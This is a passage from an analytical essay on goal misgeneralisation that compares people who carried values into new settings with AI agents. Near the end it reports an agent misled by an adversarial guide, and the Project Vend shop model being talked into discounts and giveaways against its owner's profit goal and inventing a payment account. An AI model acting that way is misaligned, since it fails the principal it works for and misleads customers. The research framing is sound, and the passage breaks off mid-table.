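| Trustors who sent their money | 54.6% | 46.2% |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 38.3% | 35.0% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for trustors. The training had changed what people expected. Trustors from the high-conflict games thought trustees would return 33 units on average, while those from the high-trust games thought 48. Dictators had no return to expect, but those from the high-trust games still gave more than twice as much as those from the high-conflict games.

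The dictators may have been judging their recipients' characters. The recipients had been through the same training, so a dictator who had met mostly defectors might have assumed the recipient was selfish and deserved little. Peysakhovich and Rand first checked this explanation by looking at the trustees. A trustee's choice takes effect only if the trustor has sent the money, so the trustee knows the trustor acted generously. If the training worked only through beliefs about character, it should have affected trustees much less than dictators. The effects were 11.6 and 13.2 percentage points, too close to tell apart, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

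In a better check, they recruited 237 American workers online, who each played four repeated games. Some met only partners who used "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Others met only partners who always defected. Each worker then divided 80 cents with a stranger who had taken no part in the games and would receive nothing else. The first group gave away 27.4% on average and the second 16.5%.

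Peysakhovich and Rand concede that they cannot entirely rule out beliefs about character as an explanation. Someone who has just met four defectors in a row may think worse of people in general, including strangers who never played. Their survey gives this some support, because after high-conflict training people agreed less that most people can be trusted, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Peysakhovich and Rand answer that this question also measures respondents' own generosity.

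A second experiment, with 122 people, makes it less likely that the training changed only participants' beliefs about how others would behave. Participants could pay to reduce the income of someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Those with high-trust training spent roughly a quarter more on punishing the most selfish acts, although they were not the victims and could gain nothing from it. They seem to have learned both to expect cooperation and to believe that people should cooperate.

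This is good evidence that people can carry a value out of the setting where they learned it. However, they had learned it only minutes earlier, and acting on it cost them little. At 30 units to the dollar, the average dictator from the high-trust games gave up about 76 cents, and only if the experimenters picked that game to pay out.

The study also had no untrained group for comparison, so the high-trust games may have made people generous, or the high-conflict games may have made them selfish. Peysakhovich and Rand predict that in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States, untrained people will resemble the high-trust group. If they are right, the participants arrived already generous, having learned a proxy goal over a lifetime among cooperators. Twenty minutes among defectors would then have partly corrected that goal, judged by the participants' own payoff.

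The result also seems to depend on the kind of training. *Spillover modes in multiplex games* (2018) reviews several experiments in which people moved from repeated to one-shot games, and reports that in all of them, favourable repeated games raised later cooperation. But Peysakhovich and Rand list some exceptions. Bohnet and Huck found in 2004 that people trusted strangers equally in one-shot games whether they had previously played with one lasting partner or a series of new ones. Herz and Taubinsky found that people cared much less about fair offers after trading in a very competitive market, and that this change persisted.

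### Habit and second thoughts

Peysakhovich and Rand favour an explanation called the *social heuristics hypothesis*. According to Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, people turn strategies that usually succeed in their social lives into automatic responses, which they then apply to new situations that resemble the old ones. With further thought, they can notice that the new situation is different and choose a more suitable response. Since cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where reputations matter, a person's first impulse towards an anonymous stranger should generally be to cooperate.

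Like goal misgeneralisation, this theory describes learning that overgeneralises, but what overgeneralises may be a habit rather than a goal. A man who has moved house may turn towards his old street on the way home from work without wanting to live there again. Similarly, if someone gives money away on impulse but would keep it after a moment's thought, her generosity may not be a value.

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 12 days, and the question is when it covered half the loaf. The answer is day 11, but many people say day 6. Among the 65 participants who got at least one puzzle wrong, high-trust training raised giving by 16 percentage points across the five decisions. Among the 31 who got them all right, it made no significant difference.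 The more reflective people apparently discarded the habit when the game changed. But the study did not assign people to be reflective, so those who were may have differed from the others in many other ways, including how well they understood the games.

A stronger test randomly assigns people to decide quickly or after a delay. If cooperation is an impulse that thought can override, people with less time to think should cooperate more. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this result in 2012 for a four-person public goods game. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered attempts to repeat the experiment. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the delayed group, compared with 15.31 in the original.

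Leaving out people who missed the deadline can produce this apparent partial success by itself. Suppose time pressure has no effect, and in each group 60% of people decide quickly and contribute 60 units each, while the other 40% decide slowly and contribute 40. If the slow people are dropped from the hurried group, its average is 60. Nobody is dropped from the other group, because everyone can wait as instructed, so its average is 52. Time pressure then appears to raise contributions by 8 units. The replication team also analysed everyone, whether or not they had kept to the time limits, and concluded that the results were consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect of time pressure.

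Later studies had mixed results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports that improved tests support the social heuristics hypothesis, while *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) reports no significant effect. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure made people less cooperative. It also argues that a person can apply an old habit to a new setting only after recognising that it resembles the old one, which may take some thought. On this view, the trader would have to see the port as similar to home before she applied her habit of dealing on trust.

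The claim that people are generous when rushed therefore has weak support. This doesn't undermine the main result of *Habits of Virtue*, because Peysakhovich and Rand varied people's training, not their thinking time. But it makes us less sure why the training worked, and whether the generosity it produced would last if people had time to think.

### Diplomats without parking fines

People outside laboratories learn their values over years. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) studies one such group, United Nations diplomats in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking tickets without penalty. They came from countries with very different standards of official honesty, and most worked in the same part of Manhattan. If we take a diplomat's own convenience as the reference objective, respect for parking rules was a proxy goal that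 no longer served it.

Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets, worth over $18 million. Egypt's diplomats averaged 141 each per year, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with an index of corruption in 149 countries, allowing for the size of each mission. A change from Nigeria's score to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer violations. The relationship was no weaker after they allowed for national income, so rich countries' ability to pay for parking spaces probably did not fully explain it.

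The index was still a poor predictor of any particular country's record. Its simple correlation with tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Kuwait had the most unpaid tickets per diplomat despite a better score than most countries, and Colombia and Ecuador had none despite fairly bad scores.

Two findings by Fisman and Miguel together make it less likely that diplomats from honest countries behaved well because they feared punishment at home, though Fisman and Miguel admit that neither is conclusive. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats breaking the rules, nearly all about the general problem rather than diplomats from the outlet's own country. They also found that diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting did not leave New York any sooner.

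Fisman and Miguel also followed individual diplomats over time. Violations increased the longer people stayed, and the proportional increase was greatest among those from the least corrupt countries. Fisman and Miguel describe the average increase as 8.4% for each additional month, but their calculation uses the logarithm of the time spent in New York, which implies a much slower rise of about 6% each time that period doubles. Their estimates imply that a diplomat from a country with Nigeria's corruption score would commit about 3.7 times as many violations in the first month as one from a country with Norway's, and about 2.8 times as many after two years.

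Some of the initial restraint may therefore have been uncertainty about what diplomats could get away with, which faded as they learned. But two years is long enough to learn that nobody collects the fines, so the difference that remained looks more like a value, or at least a habit that information alone did not remove. One weakness in the evidence is that when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record, the faster increase among people from honest countries was no longer statistically significant.

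In the autumn of 2002, New York gained the power to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations promptly fell by about 98%. A ticket counted as unpaid only after at least 100 days, so some diplomats may have kept parking illegally but started paying their tickets in time. Even with paid tickets included, the estimates imply a fall of more than 90%.

We can learn little about anyone's values from this sudden change. A diplomat who parks by a fire hydrant when there is no penalty, and stops when he might lose his plates, has wanted the same thing throughout. The change does show that people from high-corruption countries had not come to value breaking rules for its own sake, and that they were able to obey them. The relationship between violations and corruption at home also remained about as strong in proportional terms after the crackdown, so the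 penalty reduced everyone's violations without erasing the differences between countries.

### A short walk in Newcastle

Values learned at home can last for years abroad, but people's attitudes can also change surprisingly quickly in a new place. In *Being there*, Nettle, Pepper and colleagues (2014) studied two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne in England. One was prosperous. The other was among the most deprived 1% in the country and had twice the crime rate and six times the violent crime rate. Residents rated their trust in people they met for the first time on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 5.0 in the prosperous area and 3.5 in the deprived one.

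The researchers then randomly assigned 52 students who lived in neither area to visit one of them. The students spent up to about 45 minutes delivering questionnaires on foot, then answered questions about trust and paranoia, the belief that others mean to harm you. Visitors to the deprived area rated their trust in new people at 3.7, compared with 4.7 for visitors to the prosperous area, and were also more paranoid. A visit of less than an hour had apparently produced most of the difference in trust found between residents of the two areas.

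The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Neither the difference in trust (p = 0.08) nor the difference in paranoia (p = 0.09) was statistically significant by itself. Only a joint test of those two measures and trust in acquaintances was significant (p = 0.02). Nobody measured the students' trust beforehand, so any effect could have come from the walk reassuring one group or alarming the other. The students also had to write two comments about the neighbourhood just before the questionnaire, so the streets must have been fresh in their minds when they answered questions about their lives in general.

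The visit probably changed what the students expected of strangers. They were asked how much they trusted new people, and a person can come to think strangers are less honest without becoming less honest herself. Earlier work by the same team had found that residents of the two areas also behaved differently when money was at stake, including in dictator games, but the students played no such games. The students' trust in people they already knew was no lower after a visit to the deprived area, whereas residents there trusted their acquaintances less than residents of the prosperous area did. Living in an area may therefore change people's trust in acquaintances in a way that a visit cannot.

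Nettle and colleagues nonetheless raise a serious problem with inferring fixed values from stable behaviour. A person may give the same answers year after year because the same surroundings keep prompting those answers, and may change quickly after moving. The problem applies to the diplomats too, since a Norwegian in New York still worked every day among Norwegians, who may have held her to a standard of conduct that she would have dropped alone.

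Experiments that keep people in the new setting suggest that some cooperation fades. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two studies, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which players moved from repeated games that rewarded cooperation to games that did not. Cooperation fell sharply at the change, then declined further after the first decision to a very low level. Since these players had partners who also made choices, the decline may have come partly from players learning what to expect from their partners.

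That explanation works less well when the other person has no choice to make. *Behind the Paper* describes an experiment in which people came to a laboratory twice and decided how much of a windfall to share with anonymous strangers. The researchers predicted that people would arrive with generous habits from everyday life and lose them there, because generosity earned nothing. They titled their paper "Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation". If a player becomes less generous in this situation, her generosity itself seems to have weakened, at least in the laboratory. She had no repayment to expect, so she can't have learned that strangers repay less than she thought.

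The gifts to uninvolved strangers after high-trust training are the best evidence here that people carried a value over. The diplomats' lasting differences are less certain evidence of this. The visitors' answers in Newcastle are mainly evidence about expectations, and the collapse in parking violations shows people adjusting to a new penalty. If the trader is like these people, she may stop trusting strangers within her first week in the port. Her wish to deal fairly could last longer, particularly if she lodges with others from her town.

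## People who learned in conflict and then moved to peaceful settings

Suppose the trader stays in the port and raises a son there. The son learns to demand payment in advance, to hit back at anyone who cheats him and to side with his family in every quarrel. These habits keep him solvent and fairly safe. As an adult he moves to his mother's home town, where people keep their promises. Merchants offer him credit, but he suspects a trick and refuses. When a man accidentally bumps into him in the market, he punches the man. He is as shrewd and fights as well as ever, but he makes less money than his neighbours and is soon in trouble with the magistrate.

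If the reference objective is the son's income and safety, "let no injury go unanswered" was a good proxy for it in the port. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024) describe settings in which men needed a reputation for quick, violent retaliation to deter people from stealing their property. A fight that costs a herder the value of three sheep is worth it if it stops thieves from taking ten. But if the police would have stopped the thieves anyway, he loses the value of three sheep for nothing and may also go to prison.

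### Why suspicion is slow to correct itself

The trader and her son both have to learn how honest people are in a new place, but the son's task is harder. In the trust game, suppose a trustor sends 50 units, and an honest trustee returns 75 while a dishonest one returns nothing. A trustor who cares only about her own payoff should send the money if she thinks more than two thirds of trustees are honest. Suppose the trader remembers 20 earlier deals, 18 of them with honest partners, and her son remembers 20, only four of them with honest partners. Both judge honesty by counting all their deals, old and new.

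In the port, where 10% of partners are honest, the trader's estimate after *n* new deals is

(18 + 0.1*n*) / (20 + *n*)

This falls below two thirds at the ninth deal, so she soon stops trusting people. In the honest town, where 90% of partners are honest, her son's estimate is

(4 + 0.9*n*) / (20 + *n*)

This takes 40 deals to reach two thirds. The trader makes her nine deals because she expects them to pay. Her son would have to make his 40 while expecting to lose money on nearly all of them, so he never makes the first one and learns nothing. When he loses his temper and hits people, they become unfriendly, which seems to confirm his suspicions.

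He could still learn that the town is honest by watching other people trade, or by having to deal with them himself. But if he stays suspicious for years, we can't conclude that he values suspicion for its own sake, because he may never have found out that the town is honest.

### Asylum seekers in Switzerland

In *The Violent Legacy of Conflict*, Couttenier, Petrencu and colleagues (2019) studied whether asylum seekers who had lived through civil war or mass killing as children committed more violent crime as adults in Switzerland. This is hard to study in the countries where the wars took place, because most people who live through a war stay in the same surroundings, where weak courts or poverty might explain both the war and the crime.

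The researchers used Swiss police records of everyone charged with a crime from 2009 to 2016, which gave the nationality of both the accused and the victim. Privacy rules prevented them from linking these records to individual asylum seekers, so they grouped people into cohorts by nationality, age and year. They counted a cohort as exposed if its country had a civil conflict or mass killing when its members were between 1 and 12 years old.

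To separate exposure from nationality, they compared people from the same country. One of their examples takes two groups of Rwandans who came to Switzerland in 2015, one born in 1990 and the other in 1996, two years after the genocide. The older group might differ simply because of its age, so they also compared Nigerians born in the same two years, both long after Nigeria's civil war of 1967 to 1970. The effect of exposure is then

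(Rwandans born in 1990 − Rwandans born in 1996) − (Nigerians born in 1990 − Nigerians born in 1996)

where each term is the share of a group charged with a violent crime in a year. Anything that affects all Rwandans equally, such as national customs or Swiss attitudes towards them, cancels out in the first bracket. Subtracting the second bracket removes the ordinary effect of being six years older. The full analysis applied the same reasoning to all the nationalities at once and allowed for conflict that people had lived through at later ages.

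Selection could still bias the comparison. Some adults flee a war because they took part in the killing, but children under 13 are unlikely to have done so. Violent men might choose to live in violent places, but the Swiss authorities assign asylum seekers to the country's 26 cantons (regions) by population-based quotas and do not let them move to another. Finally, war might change which people leave. Couttenier and colleagues compared exposed cohorts with others on size, sex ratio, the share who came with their families and several other characteristics, and found no significant differences after allowing for nationality and age.

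In the average cohort of men, police charged 3.09% with at least one violent crime in a given year. The study's main result is that the rate was 1.085 percentage points higher among men exposed to the conflict as children than among men of the same nationality born after it, a difference equal to 35% of the average rate. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.0 points.

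Exposure had no detectable effect on women, on property crime or on people's chances of becoming victims. The effect on men was greatest for the deadliest conflicts. It showed no clear sign of fading as they grew older, and it may have been strongest for exposure before the age of six, though the estimates are too rough to be sure.

These results are group averages and do not predict what any one person will do. Together, the estimates imply that police charged about 36 in every 1,000 exposed men in a year, and would have charged about 25 in 1,000 if none of them had been exposed. More than 96% of the exposed men faced no such charge. Many may never have seen fighting, because the measure counts everyone of the right age from a country in conflict as exposed. The study counts charges, not convictions, and compares asylum seekers only with each other, so it does not show whether they are more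 violent than Swiss citizens.

### Trauma, poverty or old hostilities

Couttenier and colleagues measured the whole effect of growing up during a conflict, which may include much more than learning to fight. War can leave children poor and keep them out of school. But a ruined economy also harms children born soon after a war, and they found no increase in violence among men born up to 12 years after one. Poverty might also be expected to increase theft, but theft did not clearly rise. Adjusting for national income during childhood made little difference. In the smaller sample with income figures, the estimate was lower and not statistically significant, but this was true even without the adjustment.

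Discrimination probably cannot explain the result either. Swiss police or employers may treat foreigners unfairly, but the exposed men and their younger compatriots were foreigners of the same nationality. Discrimination would explain the gap only if those who had lived through a war faced more of it.

Trauma is harder to rule out. If a man attacks people because terrible memories have damaged his self-control, his violence is closer to a capability failure than to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The victims' nationalities offer some evidence. Couttenier and colleagues estimated how much more often men attacked Swiss citizens and their own compatriots than they attacked other foreigners. Exposure to conflict raised this extra violence by 41% against Swiss citizens and by 114% against compatriots. Trauma that made men more violent towards everyone should have raised both by about the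 same proportion.

Men born after the conflict also spent more time with their compatriots, so this contact alone does not seem to explain the result. Leaving out violence within families did not change the result either. Couttenier and colleagues suggest that hostilities between groups continued in Switzerland, and they point to documented clashes there between rival Sri Lankan political movements. However, the police recorded nationality, not ethnic group, so nobody could check whether the victims belonged to the other side in the war. Another possible explanation is that compatriots were the people most likely to bring back a traumatised man's memories.

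If the researchers are right, these men had learned hostility toward particular groups rather than a general readiness to fight. A refugee in Switzerland who meets a member of the militia that burned his village is in some ways back in his old environment. His hostility may have protected him when the militia was armed and there were no police to call, but acting on it now can put him in prison.

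### What access to work changed

Switzerland bars asylum seekers from working for their first three months. After that, 16 cantons let them look for jobs in any sector, while nine extended the ban, limited them to certain sectors or discouraged them from working. Couttenier and colleagues left out one small canton that changed its rules, estimated the effect of childhood exposure to conflict separately in each of the others, and compared the results.

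The effect was about 0.66 percentage points smaller in the cantons with open access to work, a reduction equal to roughly two thirds of the overall effect on violent crime. Opening the job market everywhere would reduce the 35% figure to an estimated 25%, while closing it everywhere would raise the figure to an estimated 48%. The effect was smaller by a similar amount in cantons that offered courses on Swiss history, customs and civic life, but language courses made no detectable difference.

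This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of exposure. The cantons chose their own policies, so those that welcomed asylum seekers into work may have differed in other ways. Couttenier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't go much beyond correlation. They had at most 25 cantons to compare, and their estimates of the reduction ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 points, not all of which were statistically significant. *The Violent Legacy of Victimization* (Couttenier, Preotu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, used data for 2009 to 2012 and put the effect of exposure at 40% instead of 35%. In another abstract of that version, Couttenier and colleagues reported that access to work eliminated the effect.

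About 80% of economic migrants in Switzerland had jobs, whereas no canton had an employment rate much above 20% among asylum seekers. Childhood exposure to conflict raised the economic migrants' violent crime by only 17% of their average rate, and this was not statistically significant. But at least a fifth of these migrants had been born in Switzerland, so many of those the researchers counted as exposed had grown up in peace. That would make any real effect look smaller.

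A job could reduce violence without changing what a man wants. Suppose he would get satisfaction worth *g* from attacking an old enemy, the police would catch him with probability *p*, and being caught would cost him *L*. He attacks if

*g* > *pL*

With *g* = 10, *p* = 1/2 and *L* = 12, he attacks because the expected cost is 6, less than the gain of 10. If he has a job that he would lose by going to prison, *L* might rise to 30 and the expected cost to 15. He would then leave his enemy alone, though he would still hate him just as much. Similarly, the diplomats in New York obeyed the parking rules once they could lose their license plates.

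Work may also change what people believe or value. A suspicious man with a job has to deal with colleagues and customers every day, an experience the trader's son avoided. We cannot tell from the comparison of cantons how much each explanation contributes.

### Civil war and yellow cards

Professional football also lets researchers compare people from many countries under the same rules. Miguel, Saiegh and Satyanath (2011), in *Civil War Exposure and Violence*, examined 5,035 player-seasons by players from 70 countries in the main European leagues between 2004 and 2006. They counted the years of civil war in each player's country since 1980 and the yellow cards, or formal warnings, he received. In the competitions they checked, about two thirds to three quarters of yellow cards were for violent fouls.

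Players from countries with more years of civil war received more cards, after controlling for age, position, playing time, quality, league and region of origin. For an African midfielder in the French league, about four more years of civil war predicted 3.6% more yellow cards, slightly more than the effect of being two years older. The average player received 2.43 cards a season, so a 3.6% increase would mean roughly one extra card every 11 seasons.

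Civil war did not predict how many goals players scored, which suggests the result was not about football in general. Referees might be prejudiced against some players, but comparing players from the same region of the world should remove much of that bias. The result also held after allowing for whether a player was a foreigner. Miguel and colleagues looked for signs that the effect faded as players spent more time in European leagues and found none, but they could have missed a gradual decline because an effect this small is hard to track over time.

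The link with childhood is less certain than in the Swiss study. Many players from countries with civil wars had probably been abroad during the fighting. Wars after a player's birth seemed to matter more than wars before it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players may therefore have inherited a tolerance for violence instead of learning it from war. It is also unclear whether the fouls served a wrong goal, since hard tackling can help a team win. Miguel and colleagues warn against applying their results to war or violent crime.

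Schläpfer's research on revenge in football suggests why retaliation can fail in a new setting. According to *Player Retaliation and Referee Sanctioning in Association Football*, a summary from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, players who suffered retaliation for a foul were less likely to foul again, but only if they came from cultures where revenge was a common theme. Retaliation therefore seems to deter fouls only when both players understand it in the same way. A player who learned to hit back among people who understood the warning may find that it does not deter his new opponents.

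### An insult in Michigan

People can also learn the habit of retaliating from parents and neighbours who inherited it from more dangerous times. Psychologists call a society a *culture of honour* if men there are expected to defend their reputations, by force if necessary. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that the southern United States is one, and that this helps to explain why it has more violence than the North.

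In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested this on white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in either the North or the South. In each of three experiments, a man working for the researchers bumped into the student and swore at him. The northerners were relatively unaffected. According to Cohen's (1998) summary, the southerners thought the insult had damaged their masculine reputations, and they showed more signs of aggression and dominance in both their behaviour and their physiology. When they were not insulted, they could be more polite than the northerners. They had learned when to be polite and when to respond to a challenge, rather than simply being more aggressive people.

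The southern students were living in a northern university town, where a reputation for toughness probably did little to protect their property, so their reactions are some evidence that a habit of defending one's honour can outlast a move. But the experiments did not randomly assign where students grew up, and other differences between southern and northern students could have contributed to the results. Southerners at one northern university may also differ from those who stayed in the South.

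The South itself is a less clear example of an outdated goal, because people there may still reward it. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the country letters from invented job applicants who said they had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Southern and western companies were more likely than northern ones to send understanding and cooperative replies. A young man who sees his neighbours forgive such a killing has reason to think that violence still protects his standing, even though it may endanger him.

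### Mistrust after the slave trade

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, studied a lesson in mistrust that may have lasted much longer. Slavers at first captured most people through wars and organised raids. Later, by their account, the insecurity led people to kidnap or trick others, including friends and relatives, and sell them. Suspicion was a sensible policy because a person who trusted a neighbour could end up enslaved.

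Nunn and Wantchekon combined estimates of how many people slavers took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of trust across Africa. They found that people whose ancestors were heavily exposed to the slave trade had less trust in their neighbours, relatives, ethnic group and local government.

Groups that were already mistrustful might have sold more of their members into slavery, in which case the trade would be a result of mistrust and not its cause. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon predicted how heavily the trade had affected each person's ancestors from how far those ancestors had lived from the coast, where the slave ships waited. They also controlled for how far from the coast the person lived now. This method works only if the ancestors' distance from the coast affects trust today through the slave trade alone. They tested that assumption in several ways, and it passed.

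The slave trade might have made people's surroundings less trustworthy instead of passing down a habit of mistrust, for example by leaving behind bad local government. We can express the two possibilities as

trust = *a* − *b* × (losses of the person's own ethnic group) − *c* × (losses in the place where the person lives now)

If *b* is large, people have inherited mistrust, and if *c* is large, they are responding to their surroundings. The two losses are the same for anyone still living where their ancestors lived, so a survey of such people could not separate *b* from *c*. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore looked at people who lived elsewhere. They concluded that most of the effect came from things people carried with them, such as norms, beliefs and values.

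We cannot tell from this finding whether people inherited a value or only a belief that others are dishonest. It also matters who did the learning, as in the ice cream example, because nobody in the survey had lived through the slave trade. If a girl's parents scold her whenever she trusts a neighbour, her upbringing rewards mistrust. Her mistrust looks like goal misgeneralisation only if we treat her family as a single learner that was trained during the slave trade and lived on after it.

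### When war increases cooperation

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies that used surveys and behavioural experiments in more than 40 countries. It found that people exposed to war violence tended to cooperate more at the local level afterwards, for example by taking a greater part in community life.

The source of danger may explain why this seems to contradict the findings on the slave trade. In many wars, people need their neighbours' help against an enemy from elsewhere, so they learn to be loyal to those nearby. During the slave trade, the danger could come from a neighbour or a cousin. People can learn both loyalty and distrust in a civil war, because they have allies and enemies among their own compatriots. The violence between compatriots in Switzerland is therefore compatible with greater loyalty within each side.

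How much the extra cooperation helps after a war depends on whether it extends to outsiders. Suppose people in a village used to give anyone 30 of 100 units in a dictator game. After a war, they might give fellow villagers 40 and outsiders either 30, as before, or only 20. A researcher who tested only gifts to villagers would find the same increase in both cases. Bauer and colleagues report some signs that war especially strengthens loyalty to one's own group, and they warn that if so, greater cooperation within communities need not lead to broader peace.

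A refugee who learned this kind of loyalty in war could do well or badly in a peaceful country, depending on whom he comes to regard as his own people. His loyalty may make him an unusually good friend to his new neighbours and colleagues if he includes them. But if he includes only those who fought on his side, he may help them generously and still treat everyone else as a threat.

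## AI systems trained to cooperate and placed among adversaries

Like the trader who moved to the port, an AI system can learn among partners who help it and then have to deal with people or programs that mislead it or try to take its money. The simplest experiment of this kind used the agent from the opening section that had to find its way to coloured spheres.

### A guide who goes the wrong way

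The agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind. In each episode, the agent enters a new simulated landscape and must visit several spheres in a circular order it isn't told. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct one after that, and loses 1 point for each wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct, so with *n* spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(*n* − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

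In training, the agent could avoid guessing by following a scripted bot that knew the order. The bot disappeared and reappeared at random. According to *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, a later version of the paper, this taught the agent to watch a useful guide, remember the route and repeat it alone. In 1,000 trials where the guide showed one of the two correct directions, every full circle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

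Shah and colleagues then replaced the guide with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. If the correct circle is A, B, C, D, E, then every step after the first on the route A, C, E, B, D is a mistake. An agent that follows this route through 20 spheres gains 1 point and loses 19, for a total of −18. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1.

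The agent followed the anti-expert anyway and kept losing points. Its latest reward was one of its inputs, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. Shah and colleagues wanted it to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, detect the penalty at the second, and then search for the right order itself. Its skills were intact, since it still got past obstacles and reached the spheres. It could not do this when its view was turned upside down.

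In training, the guide was sometimes absent, but it always visited the spheres in the correct order when present. The goals "follow the guide" and "visit the spheres in order" therefore earned the agent the same reward. When the guide was absent, the agent could still visit the spheres in the correct order by repeating the route the guide had taken.

Two features of the training probably also made following easier to learn. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the agent to predict its partner's position. This training did not reward following, but agents trained without it failed to solve even part of the task. The researchers also made the landscapes harder as the agent got better at learning from its guide. In an earlier trial in one small, flat landscape, an agent went through a stage of following and a stage of remembering, then learned to work out the order by trial and error. When the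 researchers made the task harder as training went on, agents no longer reached that last stage.

This makes it less clear that the agent had the wrong goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the finished agent could not solve the task without a guide, so it may not meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal. An agent that has never needed to test sequences for itself may not know how to respond to a penalty, which would make it closer to gullible than to wanting the wrong thing. Unclear instructions cannot explain the failure, because the agent was given none and the reward was correct.

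Researchers could decide by briefly training the agent with a mixture of honest and misleading guides. If it learned to abandon the misleading ones much faster than a new agent could learn the whole task, it would already have had most of the necessary skill. Researchers could also look at the part of its network that estimates future reward. If the estimate fell while the agent followed the anti-expert, the network would be registering the losses, but the agent would not be acting on them. If the estimate stayed high, the agent would have failed to learn from the penalties that this guide was bad.

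### Changing only the company

The anti-expert was a single partner in a single game. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a general suite for testing agents with partners they have never met. Its more than 80 test scenarios cover problems such as sharing resources and returning favours. They used reinforcement learning to produce the unfamiliar partners too, instead of designing each one by hand.

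In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), each scenario combines a *substrate*, which is the game and its physical surroundings, with a *background population* of unfamiliar agents. Researchers first train a *focal population* of agents together on the substrate. They then put some of these agents among the unfamiliar ones, usually alongside others from their own group, and score how well the focal agents perform without further training. Because the focal agents already know the substrate, any drop in performance should come from the unfamiliar agents.

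The earlier prisoner's dilemma, which lasts eight rounds on average, shows why such a test is needed. Suppose one population always cooperates and another plays tit for tat.

| Partner | Always cooperates | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent from the same population | 24 | 24 |
| Stranger who always defects | 0 | 7 |
| Each of these half the time | 12 | 15.5 |

The populations score identically when each trains among its own members, and only tests with strangers show that one of them can't defend itself. Leibo and colleagues likewise used Melting Pot to find weaknesses in standard training methods that were not apparent from performance in training.

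A low score does not show why the agents did badly. They would also score poorly if strangers confused them so much that they wandered aimlessly. To distinguish confusion from a wrong goal, a researcher would have to watch what the agents do, for example whether they still gather food efficiently while the strangers take it. The researcher could also let the agents watch the strangers cheat others before dealing with them. If the agents still cooperated, and used the same kind of information well in other games, ignorance would be a poor explanation for their cooperation. Agents that learned by competing may have the opposite problem and treat a willing partner as a rival.

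### A shop that gave things away

Language models can meet adversaries while doing ordinary business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

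Claudius refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at resisting customers on price. They talked it into providing many discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, a shop loses money on everything it marks up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed there was a problem and announced it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

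Anthropic speculates that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. If so, this looks like goal misgeneralisation. An assistant usually works for the person it is talking to, so doing what that person wants is mostly the same as serving whoever assigned the job. In the shop, Claudius talked mainly to customers but worked for an owner who wanted a profit. Participants in *Habits of Virtue* similarly stayed generous when they moved from games that rewarded generosity to games that didn't. However, if training raters preferred agreeable answers even when a refusal would have been better, the fault would lie in the reward.

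Unclear instructions are a weak explanation. According to Simon Willison's post, also titled *Project Vend*, the instructions included the words "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Some of Claudius's mistakes were capability failures that eagerness to please does not explain, because they served neither the customers nor the owner. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The cans cost $15 online, so accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit of about $85, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

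Claudius's return to offering discounts is harder to classify. If a person relapsed like this, it would be some evidence that a value was behind it. But Anthropic reports that Claudius had serious difficulty with learning and memory, so it may have lost track of what it had decided. Three experiments would help distinguish these explanations.

| Experiment | If the goal is wrong | If the model is gullible or forgetful | If the instructions were unclear |
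|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask for discounts honestly, and the model can see its costs and past losses | It gives way | It refuses | It may give way |
| The owner states that profit comes before customers' wishes | It still tends to give way | It still falls for false claims | It refuses |
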